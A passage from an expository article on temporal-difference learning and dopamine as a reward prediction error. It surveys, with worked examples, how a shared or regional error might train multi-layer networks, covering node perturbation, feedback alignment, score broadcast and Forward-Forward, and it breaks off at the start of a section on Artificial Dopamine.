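# Temporal-Difference Learning with Distributed, Dopamine-Like Error Signals: Can They Assign Credit?

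## Temporal-difference learning, dopamine and the problem of credit assignment

Temporal-difference (TD) learning is a basic method of reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns from reward and punishment instead of from worked answers. The learner predicts future reward, moves one step forward in time, predicts again using what it has just observed, and uses the difference between the two predictions, called the TD error, to correct the earlier one. Dopamine is a chemical that certain midbrain neurons release over wide areas of the brain. Since the 1990s, many neuroscientists have interpreted quick rises and falls in these neurons' firing as the TD error in the brain's reward learning.

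Even if dopamine does signal a TD error, that error measures only how wrong a prediction was. It doesn't identify which of the many cells and connections behind the prediction were at fault, and dopamine seems to deliver much the same signal to large groups of cells at once. Artificial networks with many layers usually learn from errors that an algorithm computes separately for every unit. It is an open question whether one broadcast error, or a handful that each cover their own region, could train such a network.

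### Predicting reward one step at a time

Reinforcement learning divides experience into steps. At each step the learner is in a state, which is its situation as far as it can observe it, such as a place in a maze, a position on a chessboard or a light that has just come on. It takes an action, enters a new state, and receives a reward, which is a number that may be zero or negative. A reward now usually counts for more than the same reward later, so the theory multiplies each future reward by a discount factor γ (gamma), between 0 and 1, once for every step of delay. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 two steps away counts for 0.81. The value of a state, V(s), is the discounted sum of all the reward the learner can expect from that state onward.

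Temporal-difference (TD) learning updates value estimates using later estimates, without waiting for the final outcome. Sutton (1988) gave the method its first formal treatment in *Learning to Predict by the Methods of Temporal Differences*, which opens with the example of a weather forecaster who predicts each day whether it will rain on Saturday. A conventional learner would wait until Saturday and then correct the whole week's predictions. With TD learning, a forecaster who gave a 50% chance on Monday and a 75% chance on Tuesday immediately raises the forecast for days like Monday, because Tuesday's forecast is based on more evidence.

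Written out for rewards, the error is

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

where s is the state the learner has left, s′ the state it has reached and r the reward it got on the way. The first two terms together are the better estimate, the last is the old prediction. The learner then moves the old prediction part of the way toward the better one, by adding αδ to V(s). The learning rate α (alpha) sets how far.

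A chain of two states, A and B, shows what this does. The learner always starts in A, goes to B, and then reaches the end, where it gets a reward of 1. Let γ be 0.9 and α be 0.5, and let the values of A and B both start at 0.

| Episode | Move | TD error | New value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A to B | 0 + 0.9 × 0 − 0 = 0 | V(A) = 0 |
| 1 | B to end | 1 + 0.9 × 0 − 0 = 1 | V(B) = 0.5 |
| 2 | A to B | 0 + 0.9 × 0.5 − 0 = 0.45 | V(A) = 0.225 |
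| 2 | B to end | 1 + 0.9 × 0 − 0.5 = 0.5 | V(B) = 0.75 |

In the first episode only B's value rises, because only B is next to the reward. In the second, an error appears on the move from A to B. No reward comes at that point in either episode, so the error arises only because the learner's estimate of B has changed. The error has therefore moved back toward the earlier state. With more episodes, V(B) approaches 1, V(A) approaches 0.9, and both errors shrink to zero. In a longer chain, the reward's effect would spread back one state per episode.

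Correcting one guess with another can work better than learning only from final results, as Sutton shows with a board-game example. Suppose long experience has shown that a certain position ends in a loss nine times out of ten. A player reaches a new position, moves from it into the bad one, and then happens to win. A learner that uses only results would judge the new position good. A TD learner would judge it bad because it led to the bad position, and that judgment is almost certainly right.

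State values are enough for prediction, but a learner that has to act must compare its options. A Q-value, Q(s, a), is the predicted sum of discounted future reward after taking action a in state s. Q-learning uses the same error with Q-values in it:

δ = r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

Here "max" is the highest Q-value among the actions a′ available in the new state. For small problems, a lookup table can hold the Q-values. Larger problems have far too many states for a table, so a neural network estimates the Q-values instead. The network consists of layers of simple units, each of which multiplies its inputs by adjustable connection strengths, or "weights", adds them up and passes the result on. *Temporal-Difference Learning Using Distributed Error Signals* (Guan, Verch and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual training method. Each training step changes the network's weights to reduce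 the square of the TD error. A separate copy of the network, which that step does not change, supplies the estimate for the next state, which helps keep learning stable.

### How dopamine came into it

TD learning has roots in animal psychology. If a rat has learned that a light predicts food, and experimenters then add a sound to the light, the rat learns almost nothing about the sound, because the food is no longer a surprise. Psychologists call this blocking. *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors* (Dudhabhate and Costa, 2026) traces the path from blocking to the Rescorla–Wagner model of 1972, in which the size of the surprise on each trial sets how much the animal learns, and then to the TD methods of Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto, which apply the same idea at each moment within a trial.

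Meanwhile, the neurophysiologist Wolfram Schultz and his group were recording from single dopamine neurons in monkeys. Sutton and Barto (2018) describe the experiments in *Reinforcement Learning*, the field's standard textbook. In one, monkeys pressed a lever after a light came on and got a drop of apple juice. At first, many of the neurons fired a short burst when the juice arrived. With training, that response faded and the burst came at the light instead. The experimenters then gave the same monkeys two levers, plus an instruction light that came on one second before the trigger and showed which lever would deliver juice. The burst moved again, to the instruction light. When a monkey pressed the wrong lever and got nothing, many of the neurons dropped sharply below their resting firing rate shortly after the juice's usual time, though no external cue marked that moment.

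Montague, Dayan and Sejnowski (1996) fitted a TD model to data of this kind. Read Montague recalled to the Cognitive Neuroscience Society that the paper was rejected seven times before it was published. *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward* (Schultz, Dayan and Montague, 1997) then presented recordings and theory together.

The two-state chain shows why the fit impressed people. Let A be the light and B the moment just before the juice. Before any learning, the juice produces an error of 1, which corresponds to a burst of firing. After full training, V(B) is 1, so the juice produces an error of 1 − 1 = 0 and no response. The burst has moved to the light. The monkey cannot predict when the light will come, and most moments of waiting lead only to more waiting, so the value of the waiting period stays near 0. The light therefore produces an error of about 0 + 0.9 × 0.9 − 0 = 0.81. If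 the juice fails to come, the error is 0 − 1 = −1. Neurons cannot fire at a negative rate, so in the model a negative error corresponds to a dip below the resting rate.

The model does not fit the data perfectly. Schultz and colleagues found each type of response in only 55 to 80% of the dopamine neurons. Their model also needs a separate internal state for every moment after the light to time the dip, and they acknowledged that almost nothing was known about how the brain keeps such a record. Sutton and Barto describe a harder case for the model, in which the juice comes early. Dopamine neurons respond to the early juice, as the model predicts, but the simple model also predicts a dip at the time when the juice would normally have come, and the neurons show none. Later versions fix this by changing how the model represents time, for example by letting the reward cancel the countdown that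 the cue started. According to *A dopamine mechanism for reward maximization*, small error signals do move backward from the reward toward the cue in some learning tasks, as in the table above.

Three decades later, Dudhabhate and Costa count the resemblance between dopamine signals and reward prediction errors among the most replicated findings in neuroscience. They also think the field is probably moving toward a framework that either improves TD learning considerably or drops it, because dopamine also contributes to learning without reward and some dopamine neurons track quite different variables. They find the classic pattern clearest in the pathway from the midbrain to the nucleus accumbens, where Guan and colleagues pose the problem of how cells share out the error.

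### The circuit

Dopamine neurons have their cell bodies mainly in two midbrain clusters, the ventral tegmental area (VTA) and the substantia nigra pars compacta. Their axons, the long fibres that carry a neuron's output, run forward to the frontal cortex and, most densely, to the basal ganglia, a set of cell groups low in the forebrain. Most signals enter the basal ganglia through the striatum, which is also the main target of midbrain dopamine. Almost the whole cerebral cortex sends the striatum information about what the animal senses, its internal state and its movements. Researchers connect the upper, or dorsal, striatum chiefly with choosing actions and the lower, or ventral, striatum with judging how good things are. The nucleus accumbens is part of the ventral striatum, toward the front.

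Most cells in the striatum are medium spiny neurons, named for the tiny spines that cover their branches. A fibre from the cortex forms a contact, called a synapse, at the tip of a spine, and a dopamine fibre releases dopamine at or near the stem of the same spine. Activity from the cortex, the activity of the medium spiny neuron itself and dopamine therefore meet within a very small space. Sutton and Barto point out that this arrangement would suit a three-factor rule, under which a synapse changes by the product of all three. Since the dopamine comes after the activity that led to it, the rule also needs an eligibility trace, a short-lived mark at the recently active synapse on which the later signal can act.

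Guan and colleagues describe the standard picture as a loop. Neurons in the accumbens encode the predicted value of actions in their firing, and their output reaches the VTA, which also receives signals about actual rewards, such as sugar on the tongue. Dopamine neurons fire according to the difference between the two, and the dopamine they release back in the accumbens adjusts the synapses that made the prediction. Guan and colleagues acknowledge that this picture is simplified and that competing accounts exist. According to Sutton and Barto, nobody yet understands exactly how dopamine neurons compute the difference.

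The shape of the return path matters most for credit assignment. A single dopamine axon contacts roughly 500,000 spines and releases dopamine at 100 to 1,000 times as many sites as a typical neuron's axon reaches. According to Guan and colleagues, dopamine neurons release it in synchronous bursts, and its concentration near the synapses is even across a local area, although it can differ between parts of the accumbens. Schultz (2015), in *Neuronal Reward and Decision Signals*, wrote of "a global reward signal to striatum and frontal cortex".

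### Credit over time and credit within the network

Credit assignment refers to two different problems. Schultz and colleagues illustrate temporal credit assignment with a rat in a maze that takes a wrong turn but doesn't find out until it reaches a dead end many steps later. The problem is to work out which move was the mistake. TD learning deals with this by giving every position a value. Once the rat has learned what lies beyond the wrong turn, taking it immediately produces a negative error.

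Structural credit assignment is the problem of working out which units and connections inside the learner caused an error. Even if we know exactly when a prediction was too low, a million weights may have contributed to the error. From here on, "credit assignment" without an adjective means structural credit assignment.

Backpropagation, the usual solution, starts with the error at the network's output and works backward. Suppose the output unit's prediction is too low by 1, and two units in the layer below feed into it through connections of weight 2 and −1. More activity in the first unit would have raised the prediction, so backpropagation gives it an error of 2 × 1 = 2. More activity in the second would have lowered it, so that unit gets an error of −1 × 1 = −1. If a unit feeds several units above it, backpropagation adds up the contributions from all of them. It then scales the result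 by how strongly the unit's output was responding to its input at the time, and repeats the calculation for the next layer down. Once every unit has an error, each connection changes in proportion to the error of the unit it leads to, multiplied by the activity that came in along it.

Sutton wrote in 1988 that backpropagation determines which parts of a network to change, while TD methods determine how each output in a series should change, and that the two combine easily. By then, Charles Anderson had used both in a program that learned to balance a broomstick and solve the Towers of Hanoi puzzle. Deep Q-learning still computes a TD error at the output and uses backpropagation to distribute it through the layers.

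Dopamine could supply the brain with the temporal-difference error, but Guan and colleagues know of no mechanism for neurons in the nucleus accumbens to pass one another the individual errors that backpropagation would require. On the classic view, every neuron receives the same single number as its error.

The 1997 model can learn from a shared error because it has only one layer of weights. Its prediction is a weighted sum of its inputs, and each weight changes in proportion to its own input times δ, so a synapse needs only its own input and the broadcast δ. With a hidden layer in between, a shared error is no longer enough. The two units in the example above would both receive 1, whereas backpropagation would give them 2 and −1.

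Schultz and colleagues warned that simple models like theirs may be able to learn from a single number only where the range of choices is small. They also thought that errors should go mainly to the regions that made the predictions, because otherwise one region of cortex would have to deal with the consequences of another's wrong predictions. This suggests using regional errors, which are several shared errors, each derived from one region's own prediction. Sutton and Barto also mention that vector-valued errors, which have more than one component, might help with credit assignment. Recordings from different groups of dopamine neurons have since suggested that a single uniform broadcast is too simple a description of the dopamine signal.

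Current methods cannot directly measure which synapses receive credit, or how much. Tyulmankov (2024) notes in *Computational models of learning and synaptic plasticity* that following the strength of even one synapse over time is still hard. Doing so for a whole circuit in a behaving animal is harder. Much of the argument therefore relies on models, which can show only that a certain kind of signal is enough for learning. Supporting the claim that the brain has such a signal requires measurements of dopamine. The best test of whether the brain learns from that signal is to alter it in living tissue and see whether learning changes as predicted.

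## Theory: what a shared error can and cannot teach a network

The 1997 dopamine model could learn from one broadcast error because it computed its prediction with a single layer of weights. The algebra shows why one error is enough in that case and which additional quantity a second layer requires.

### One layer of weights

Suppose the learner receives each state as a list of input activities x₁, x₂ and so on, and predicts its value as their weighted sum, V = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …, or V = w·x for short. Call the better estimate the target, T = r + γV(s′), so that δ = T − V. Training should shrink half the squared error, ½(T − V)². *Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation*, a set of lecture slides, derives the rule by treating T as a fixed number. The slope of the squared error with respect to weight wᵢ is then −δxᵢ, and a small step down that slope gives

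Δwᵢ = αδxᵢ

where Δ means "the change in". This is the 1997 model's rule. The lookup table in the previous section is a special case, with one input per state that equals 1 when the learner is in that state and 0 otherwise.

The target T is not really fixed, because V(s′) depends on the same weights. The rule leaves out that dependence and follows only part of the true gradient, so it is called a semi-gradient rule. The full gradient would give Δwᵢ = αδ(xᵢ − γxᵢ′), where xᵢ′ is the same input one step later. That rule would also pull the later prediction toward the earlier one, although the later one rests on more evidence, and each synapse would have to combine its inputs from two moments. The semi-gradient rule usually learns faster, and in the linear case it converges reliably. A shared error therefore does not impair learning in a network with one layer of weights.

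### A hidden layer and the missing factor

Now put a layer of hidden units between input and prediction. Hidden unit j adds up its inputs to get aⱼ = Σᵢ wⱼᵢxᵢ, and its activity is hⱼ = f(aⱼ), where f is some fixed response curve. The prediction is V = Σⱼ uⱼhⱼ, where uⱼ is the unit's outgoing weight. Holding the target fixed as before, the exact updates are

Δuⱼ = αδhⱼ

Δwⱼᵢ = αδ uⱼ f′(aⱼ) xᵢ

The first line is the linear rule again, so the top layer can learn from a shared error. In the second line, δ is the broadcast, xᵢ is the activity arriving at the synapse, and f′(aⱼ) is the steepness of the unit's response curve at that moment, which could be available within the unit. The remaining factor, uⱼ, is the strength of a synapse on a different cell. The weight transport problem is that the learning signal must carry uⱼ back to unit j. In a deeper network, the combined effect of every path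 from the unit to the output takes the place of uⱼ.

An example network has one input of 1 and two linear hidden units, with activities 0.6 and 0.4 and fixed outgoing weights of +1 and −1. Its prediction is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, so with a target of 1 the error is 0.8. The step size is 0.1.

| | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before learning | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| After a backpropagation step | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0.36 |
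| After a shared-error step | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.20 |

Backpropagation raises the first unit by 0.1 × 0.8 × 1 = 0.08 and lowers the second by the same amount. The shared error raises both by 0.08, and the two changes cancel at the output. In this network, a shared-error step changes the prediction by αδ(u₁ + u₂), while backpropagation changes it by αδ(u₁² + u₂²), which never moves the prediction in the wrong direction. If u₂ were −2, u₁ + u₂ would be −1 and the shared error would make the prediction worse.

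The example holds the outgoing weights fixed. If they also learn, the prediction improves even when the hidden layer learns nothing useful, because the top layer can learn to use whatever the hidden units compute. So better predictions from a deep network trained with a shared error do not by themselves show that its hidden layers learned anything.

Each way around the problem replaces uⱼ with something a cell could plausibly have.

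### Correlating noise with reward

Random variation in a unit's activity can reveal how that unit affects the outcome. Williams (1992), in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*, gave this idea a general form for networks whose units behave partly at random. His REINFORCE rules change the weights, on average, along the gradient of expected reward, without any unit computing that gradient.

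Node perturbation is a close relative. The network runs once normally, with squared error E, and once with a small random disturbance ξⱼ added to each unit, with squared error E′. Every unit receives the same number, E′ − E, and applies

Δwⱼᵢ = −(α/σ²)(E′ − E) ξⱼxᵢ

where σ² is the variance of the noise. If the error fell, each unit moves toward its own disturbance. If the error rose, it moves the other way. The broadcast is the same for all units, but the disturbances differ, so the changes can differ too.

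In the example above, suppose each disturbance is either +0.1 or −0.1, which gives four equally likely combinations. E, defined as half the squared error, starts at 0.32.

| Noise in unit 1 | Noise in unit 2 | Prediction | E′ − E | Change in unit 1 | Change in unit 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +0.1 | +0.1 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| +0.1 | −0.1 | 0.4 | −0.14 | +0.14 | −0.14 |
| −0.1 | +0.1 | 0.0 | +0.18 | +0.18 | −0.18 |
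| −0.1 | −0.1 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | | | | +0.08 | −0.08 |

The averages are exactly the changes that backpropagation makes, but no single trial gives them, and half the trials contribute nothing to learning. With thousands of units, each one's effect on the error is obscured by the effects of all the others.

In *Learning curves for stochastic gradient descent in linear feedforward networks*, Werfel, Xie and Seung calculated how much this slows learning in a single-layer linear network with N inputs and M outputs. They compared exact gradient descent, node perturbation and weight perturbation, which disturbs every weight separately. At each method's best step size, the error shrinks per training example by a fraction of about 1/N for exact gradients, 1/(MN) for node perturbation and 1/(MN²) for weight perturbation. In their simulated network, with 20 inputs and 25 outputs, these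 rates are 5%, 0.2% and 0.01%. Each perturbation method is slower than exact gradient descent by a factor equal to its number of independent noise sources. Weight perturbation searches a space with MN dimensions, only one of which lies along the gradient, so averaging out the rest takes about MN samples.

If the steps are small enough, all three methods learn at the same rate, because disturbances at right angles to the gradient barely affect the error. Exact gradients allow much larger steps. Werfel and colleagues saw the same pattern in a nonlinear network with 10 hidden units. The three learning curves matched at a step size of 0.0004, but weight perturbation failed at 0.004 and both perturbation methods failed at 0.04. In the 2005 journal version, they add that node perturbation can rival gradient descent when there are few output units, but that these results depend on the inputs and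 the task.

A value network has only one output, but its hidden units need noise too. In *On the Stability and Scalability of Node Perturbation Learning*, Hiratani, Mehta and colleagues (2022) found that learning time hardly depends on the width of the hidden layer in linear networks with one such layer. According to their supplementary derivations, this is because the largest safe step shrinks with the cube root of the width, while the hidden weights grow by the same factor, and larger weights speed up learning. But if the network cannot match its target exactly, the random updates make the weights drift until they become very large and learning breaks down. Keeping the weights at a fixed size prevents this but biases the updates. The analysis represents the mismatch as random noise in the target. Rewards that vary by chance add the same kind of noise, so TD learning looks especially prone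 to this failure.

Later work has narrowed the gap with backpropagation, though it needs more computation. Dalm, van Gerven and Ahmad (2023), in *Node Perturbation Can Effectively Train Multi-Layer Neural Networks*, removed correlations between the inputs to each layer, which makes a unit's effect easier to separate from its neighbors'. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, their best variant almost kept up with backpropagation in a network with three hidden layers. That variant disturbs one layer at a time, so it needs an extra pass through the network for every layer. On Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, the methods learned almost nothing with one noise sample per update, but with 100 the best variant closely followed backpropagation's learning curve. One of the variants also worked almost as well when both passes were noisy, which matters for brains because neurons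 have no noise-free pass to compare with.

Weight perturbation shows most clearly how much more training a shared error can require. *Approaching Backpropagation Accuracy with Weight Perturbation on MNIST* (Inoue, 2026) reports about 97% accuracy on a standard set of handwritten digits, against 97.5 to 98% for backpropagation in the same network with one hidden layer. The run took up to 450,000 updates on batches of 4,000 to 10,000 images, which is 30,000 passes through the training set at the smaller batch size. After ten passes, weight perturbation reached 90.2% and backpropagation 97.4%, and with five hidden layers weight perturbation reached only 73.1%.

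Using dopamine as the broadcast raises a further problem. The TD error, δ, can directly guide the choice of actions, because a positive δ means that a variation in the animal's behavior turned out better than expected. But to improve the value prediction itself, the units need to know whether the noise reduced the size of the error, which is a change in δ². On the classic view, dopamine signals δ with its sign, so an unusually large burst means that the outcome was better than predicted, not that the prediction improved.

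### Fixing the signs

In the worked example, the shared error failed because one outgoing weight was negative. If all outgoing weights are positive, raising any hidden unit raises the prediction, so a shared error gives every update the right sign. The same holds in deeper networks if every weight above the first layer is positive and no unit's response falls as its input rises. The sizes of the updates are still wrong, because units with large and small outgoing weights get the same error. Clark, Abbott and Chung (2021), in *Credit Assignment Through Broadcasting a Global Error Vector*, credit this observation to earlier work on networks with a single output. They call the restriction to one output "highly limiting" for classification. It does not restrict a network that estimates a state value, since V is a single number.

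Clark and colleagues extended the principle to several outputs. In their networks, every unit holds a list of K numbers, one per output, and all the weights above the first layer are positive. The network broadcasts the whole list of K output errors to every unit, and an active unit changes each incoming weight in proportion to how well the list arriving there matches the error list:

Δwⱼᵢ = −η Gⱼ Σₖ hᵢₖeₖ

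eₖ is the error of output k (prediction minus target), hᵢₖ is the k-th number of the sending unit, and Gⱼ is 1 if the receiving unit is active and 0 if not. They proved that each of these changes has the same sign as the true gradient on every training example. The rule uses a vector-valued error and no feedback wiring specific to any unit.

The method did well on small problems. On the handwritten digits, a fully connected network had an error rate of 1.87% with the broadcast rule and 1.93% with backpropagation. On CIFAR-10, a network with convolutional layers, which apply the same small filters all over an image, had an error rate of 33.7% with the broadcast rule and 30.9% with backpropagation. The architecture accounts for some of the error, since an ordinary convolutional network without either constraint reached 28.8% with backpropagation. The forward pass also takes K times as much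 computation because every unit carries K numbers.

Clark and colleagues sketched two ways a brain might do this, which make different predictions about neuromodulators such as dopamine. If a group of K neurons represents each unit, K distinct error signals should each reach the right synapses, so the signal would differ from place to place. If one neuron handles the K numbers in turn, the signal would be uniform in space and change from moment to moment.

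### Random feedback

Feedback alignment keeps the structure of backpropagation but sends the errors back through fixed random weights in place of copies of the forward ones. Direct feedback alignment is simpler still, because it skips the intermediate layers and sends the output errors straight to every hidden unit through random weights. In a value network with one output, this gives

Δwⱼᵢ = αδ dⱼ f′(aⱼ) xᵢ

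where dⱼ is a random number, fixed for good, that stands in for uⱼ. Every cell receives the same δ but has its own fixed sensitivity to it, which may be negative.

This can work even though dⱼ doesn't depend on uⱼ, because learning changes uⱼ too. Suppose that in the worked example the second unit has dⱼ = +1, though its outgoing weight is −1. An error of 0.8 wrongly raises the unit's activity. The same error also raises its outgoing weight, by αδh = 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.032, to −0.968. If this goes on long enough, the outgoing weight turns positive, matching the sign of dⱼ, and the feedback becomes correct.

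A plain shared error is the special case in which every dⱼ is 1, so it can also push the forward weights toward agreement, which here means toward positive values. Clark and colleagues saw this when they used their broadcast rule without the positivity constraint. The networks still learned, but less well than with backpropagation. The convolutional network's error rate on CIFAR-10 was 38.4%, compared with 30.5% for backpropagation. So hidden layers can learn from a shared error when all the weights can change, but this is not guaranteed.

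The weight updates in direct feedback alignment start out at about a right angle to the true gradient, no better than a random direction, and improve as the weights adapt. In convolutional layers they hardly align with the gradient at all. With the usual mix of positive and negative weights, Clark and colleagues measured 44.1% error on CIFAR-10 for a convolutional network trained this way, against 28.8% with backpropagation. Feedback alignment also generally needs a separate network of cells to carry errors, which they consider biologically unrealistic. If the network had a single output, each cell would need only its own fixed response to one error signal.

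### A prediction for each region

The remaining way to shorten the path between a unit and its error is to bring the error closer. Each layer ℓ makes its own prediction from its own activity and computes its own TD error:

Vˡ = Σⱼ uⱼˡhⱼˡ

δˡ = r + γVˡ(s′) − Vˡ(s)

These are regional errors, of the kind Schultz and colleagues had in mind, and none has to cross from one layer to another. Within a layer, however, the hidden-layer derivation still applies, so a unit's update contains uⱼˡ, its weight in the local prediction. Regional errors therefore turn one deep credit assignment problem into many shallow ones, each of which still needs one of the other solutions or some way for a cell to access that nearby weight.

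Dellaferrera and Kreiman (2022), in *Error-driven Input Modulation*, point out the same remaining problem in image classifiers that train each layer on its own local error. Each local classifier reintroduces weight transport, and the extra classifiers add a good deal of computation. A lower layer also learns whatever helps its own prediction, which may not be what the layers above it need. Artificial Dopamine, the 2024 algorithm that gives each layer its own TD error, is a test of how much this mismatch matters in practice.

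Regional errors also work well with learning from noise. If each layer has its own error to reduce, the effect of disturbing one unit has to be separated only from the effects of disturbing other units in the same layer. Dalm and colleagues cite work by Mengye Ren and others that made perturbation learning less noisy by adding many local errors to a network.

### Decorrelating activity from the error

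The methods so far replace uⱼ with a substitute. Another approach starts from the fact that the best possible predictor's error averages zero for every input, since otherwise correcting the prediction for that input would improve it. The error is therefore uncorrelated with anything computed from the input, including the activity of every hidden unit. If a hidden unit's activity does correlate with the error, the network's predictions could still be improved.

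Uzun, Erdogan and colleagues (2026), in *Score Broadcast and Decorrelation*, turned this into a learning rule for most standard measures of error. The signal to broadcast, which they call the score, is the slope of the error measure with respect to the network's output. For squared error this is prediction minus target, or −δ in the notation here. Each hidden unit keeps a running average Cⱼ of its own activity multiplied by the error, and training pushes that average toward zero. For a network with one output, the simplest form of the rule is

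Δwⱼᵢ = −η Cⱼ δ f′(aⱼ) xᵢ

This is a three-factor rule whose third factor is the broadcast error, scaled by the unit's own record of past correlation. Theorists of plasticity usually assume the third factor, but Uzun and colleagues derive it from the error measure.

Their guarantees concern the ideal case. For the best predictor, the correlations are all zero. Conversely, for convex error measures such as squared error, if the network's features are rich enough to approximate any function of the input, zero correlation with all of them implies that the predictor is optimal. Neither result shows that a finite network will reach that optimum. The practical rule also omits part of its objective's gradient, because that part would require signals from deeper layers.

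In the worked example, both hidden units are active while the prediction is too low, so both correlate positively with δ. With a step size of 0.1 and no memory of earlier inputs, the rule lowers both activities, to 0.56 and 0.37, and the prediction falls from 0.2 to about 0.19. A single step can thus make the prediction worse, so the evidence for the method has to come from many inputs. Uzun and colleagues found that the updates pointed partly in the same direction as backpropagation's throughout training. They reported the following accuracies, in percent, on two image tasks.

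| Method | CIFAR-10 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Backpropagation | 78.5 | 39.9 |
| Score broadcast, expanded signal | 70.0 | 31.4 |
| Score broadcast | 69.2 | 28.3 |
| Earlier decorrelation method (squared error) | 66.4 | 18.5 |
| Clark and colleagues' error vector | 66.3 | 18.8 |
| Direct feedback alignment | 65.3 | 17.5 |

The CIFAR-10 figure for the error vector comes from a different network, so the comparison is only rough. On the harder task, score broadcast does much better than the older broadcast methods but is still more than eight points behind backpropagation. The gap widens in deeper networks. In a wide 20-layer network, an extended version of the method reached 75.9% on CIFAR-10, while backpropagation reached 94.5%.

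The "expanded signal" in the table is directly relevant to dopamine. A network with few outputs broadcasts few error numbers, which put few constraints on a wide hidden layer, and a value network broadcasts just one. Uzun and colleagues enlarge the broadcast by adding copies of the error multiplied by quantities that depend on the input, such as the network's own confidence. If the original error averages zero for every input, so do the copies. The TD error of the correct value function likewise averages zero in every state, so the principle should extend to TD learning, with different dopamine neurons carrying differently scaled versions of one TD error. Uzun and colleagues tested the method on classification and a regression task, not on reinforcement learning.

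### Adding time: eligibility traces and TD(λ)

All these rules assume that the error arrives while the activity that caused it is still going on. Dopamine often arrives later, which is why a three-factor rule needs an eligibility trace. The simplest model of plasticity, as Tyulmankov writes it, changes a synapse in proportion to the activity on its two sides, Δwⱼᵢ = ηxᵢhⱼ. With a trace, the synapse stores that product as eⱼᵢ, which fades over time, and changes only when the third signal arrives:

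eⱼᵢ(t) = γλ eⱼᵢ(t−1) + g(hⱼ) xᵢ

Δwⱼᵢ = αδ(t) eⱼᵢ(t)

The function g is the relevant measure of the receiving cell's activity, λ (between 0 and 1) sets how slowly the trace fades, and dopamine supplies δ(t).

This is nearly TD(λ), which Sutton and Barto cover in their textbook. TD(λ) has the same two lines, but at each step it adds to the trace the exact derivative of the prediction with respect to the weight. For a linear value function, that derivative is xᵢ, so the trace records only the incoming activity. With λ = 0, the trace keeps nothing from earlier steps, and the rule reduces to ordinary TD learning.

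In the two-state chain from the previous section, with γ = 0.9 and α = 0.5, ordinary TD learning left V(A) at 0 after the first episode. With λ = 0.8, A's trace has faded to 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 by the time the reward arrives, so the error of 1 raises V(A) by 0.5 × 1 × 0.72 = 0.36 in the first episode.

With a hidden layer, the exact effect of a weight on the prediction is uⱼf′(aⱼ)xᵢ. If g is the steepness f′(aⱼ), the three-factor rule stores f′(aⱼ)xᵢ, which lacks only the cell's output weight uⱼ. A trace therefore lets a late error be credited to the right moment, but it doesn't identify which cells were responsible. A longer trace only spreads the misassigned credit over more steps. To combine a trace with node perturbation, the synapse would have to store ξⱼxᵢ, the product of its input and the cell's own random deviation, until the broadcast arrives. It would also have to distinguish that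 deviation from the cell's ordinary response to its inputs.

von Hünerbein, Benitez and colleagues (2026), in *Dendritic structure enables powerful plasticity*, think that no global third factor will be enough for complex tasks, because neuromodulators spread slowly and with little precision in space or time. In the models they favor, a neuron's branches hold a separate signal from its cell body, and the difference between the two gives each cell its own error. In one such model, a neuron's branches learn to predict its later activity and then to predict those predictions, so that learned anticipation spreads backward in time much as it does in TD(λ). If the predicted activity is tied to reward, the neuron learns a discounted forecast of future reward without waiting for a broadcast.

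## Simulated agents: Artificial Dopamine, which gives each layer its own error

Even with regional errors, a hidden unit's learning update depends on how the unit affects its own region's prediction. In Artificial Dopamine, which Guan and colleagues presented at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2024, every layer predicts Q-values and learns from its own error, and the current activity of another unit in the same layer supplies that effect.

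### The idea from Forward-Forward

Artificial Dopamine builds on Forward-Forward, a way of training image classifiers that Geoffrey Hinton proposed in 2022. Forward-Forward replaces backpropagation's forward and backward passes with two forward passes, one on real ("positive") data and one on false ("negative") data, and trains each layer separately to tell the two apart. Adamson (2025), in *The Forward-Forward Algorithm*, describes the usual arrangement for handwritten digits. The label is encoded by marking one of the image's first ten pixels, which lie in its black border. Positive examples have the right label, and negative examples have a wrong one.

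Each layer's score is its goodness, g, the sum of its squared activities. The layer should push g above a threshold for positive data and below it for negative data. A logistic function turns the distance from the threshold into p, the layer's estimate of the probability that the data are positive. If the units have a ReLU response, meaning that a unit outputs its summed input when that is positive and zero otherwise, following the gradient gives

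Δwⱼᵢ = 2α(y − p)hⱼxᵢ

where y is 1 for positive data and 0 for negative data. This is a three-factor rule, and y − p is a shared error for the whole layer. It contains no outgoing weight because goodness has no adjustable weights. More activity in any unit always means more goodness, so a shared error has the right sign for every unit, as it does in a network whose outgoing weights are all positive.

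Forward-Forward also divides each layer's activities by their overall size before passing them on. Suppose two units have activities of 3 and 4 for a positive example and 0.3 and 0.4 for a negative one. Their goodness is 25 for the positive example and 0.25 for the negative one, so without the division the next layer could separate the examples just by copying its input, and it would learn nothing new. After the division, both examples become 0.6 and 0.8, so the next layer has to find some difference in the pattern.

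Hinton found that later layers still improved on earlier ones, although no layer received an error from the layers above it. Guan and colleagues took this as a hint that dopamine might work similarly. If layers that each reduce their own error end up helping one another, brain regions that each receive their own dopamine signal might too.

How much the layers cooperate is debatable. According to *Energy-Efficient Supervised Learning with a Binary Stochastic Forward-Forward Algorithm* (2025), the method in effect fits a sequence of networks with one hidden layer each, rather than one deep network. Adamson trained networks of 2 to 32 layers on the digits, with 30 random starting points for each design, and found that deeper layers took longer to reach a given accuracy. The number of layers above a given layer made little difference to how long it took, as expected when those layers don't affect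 its training.

Yao, Chen and Kuo (2026), in *HCL-FF*, identify two weaknesses. The lowest layers have to attempt the full classification, and the normalization between layers discards the size of the activity, which is all that the training has shaped. Their version trains lower layers on coarse groups of classes and upper layers on finer ones, and adds a second objective that makes the normalized patterns of images from the same class more alike. Their 17-layer network reached 91.68% accuracy on CIFAR-10, which beat a standard 20-layer network trained with backpropagation, but not a wider one with as many parameters as theirs. Local training can thus work well on images, with considerable help from the design of the objectives.

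### Inside one layer

Forward-Forward only has to classify data as real or fake, but a layer that predicts a Q-value has to get the size of that value right. Guan and colleagues therefore replaced goodness with a readout that the layer learns.

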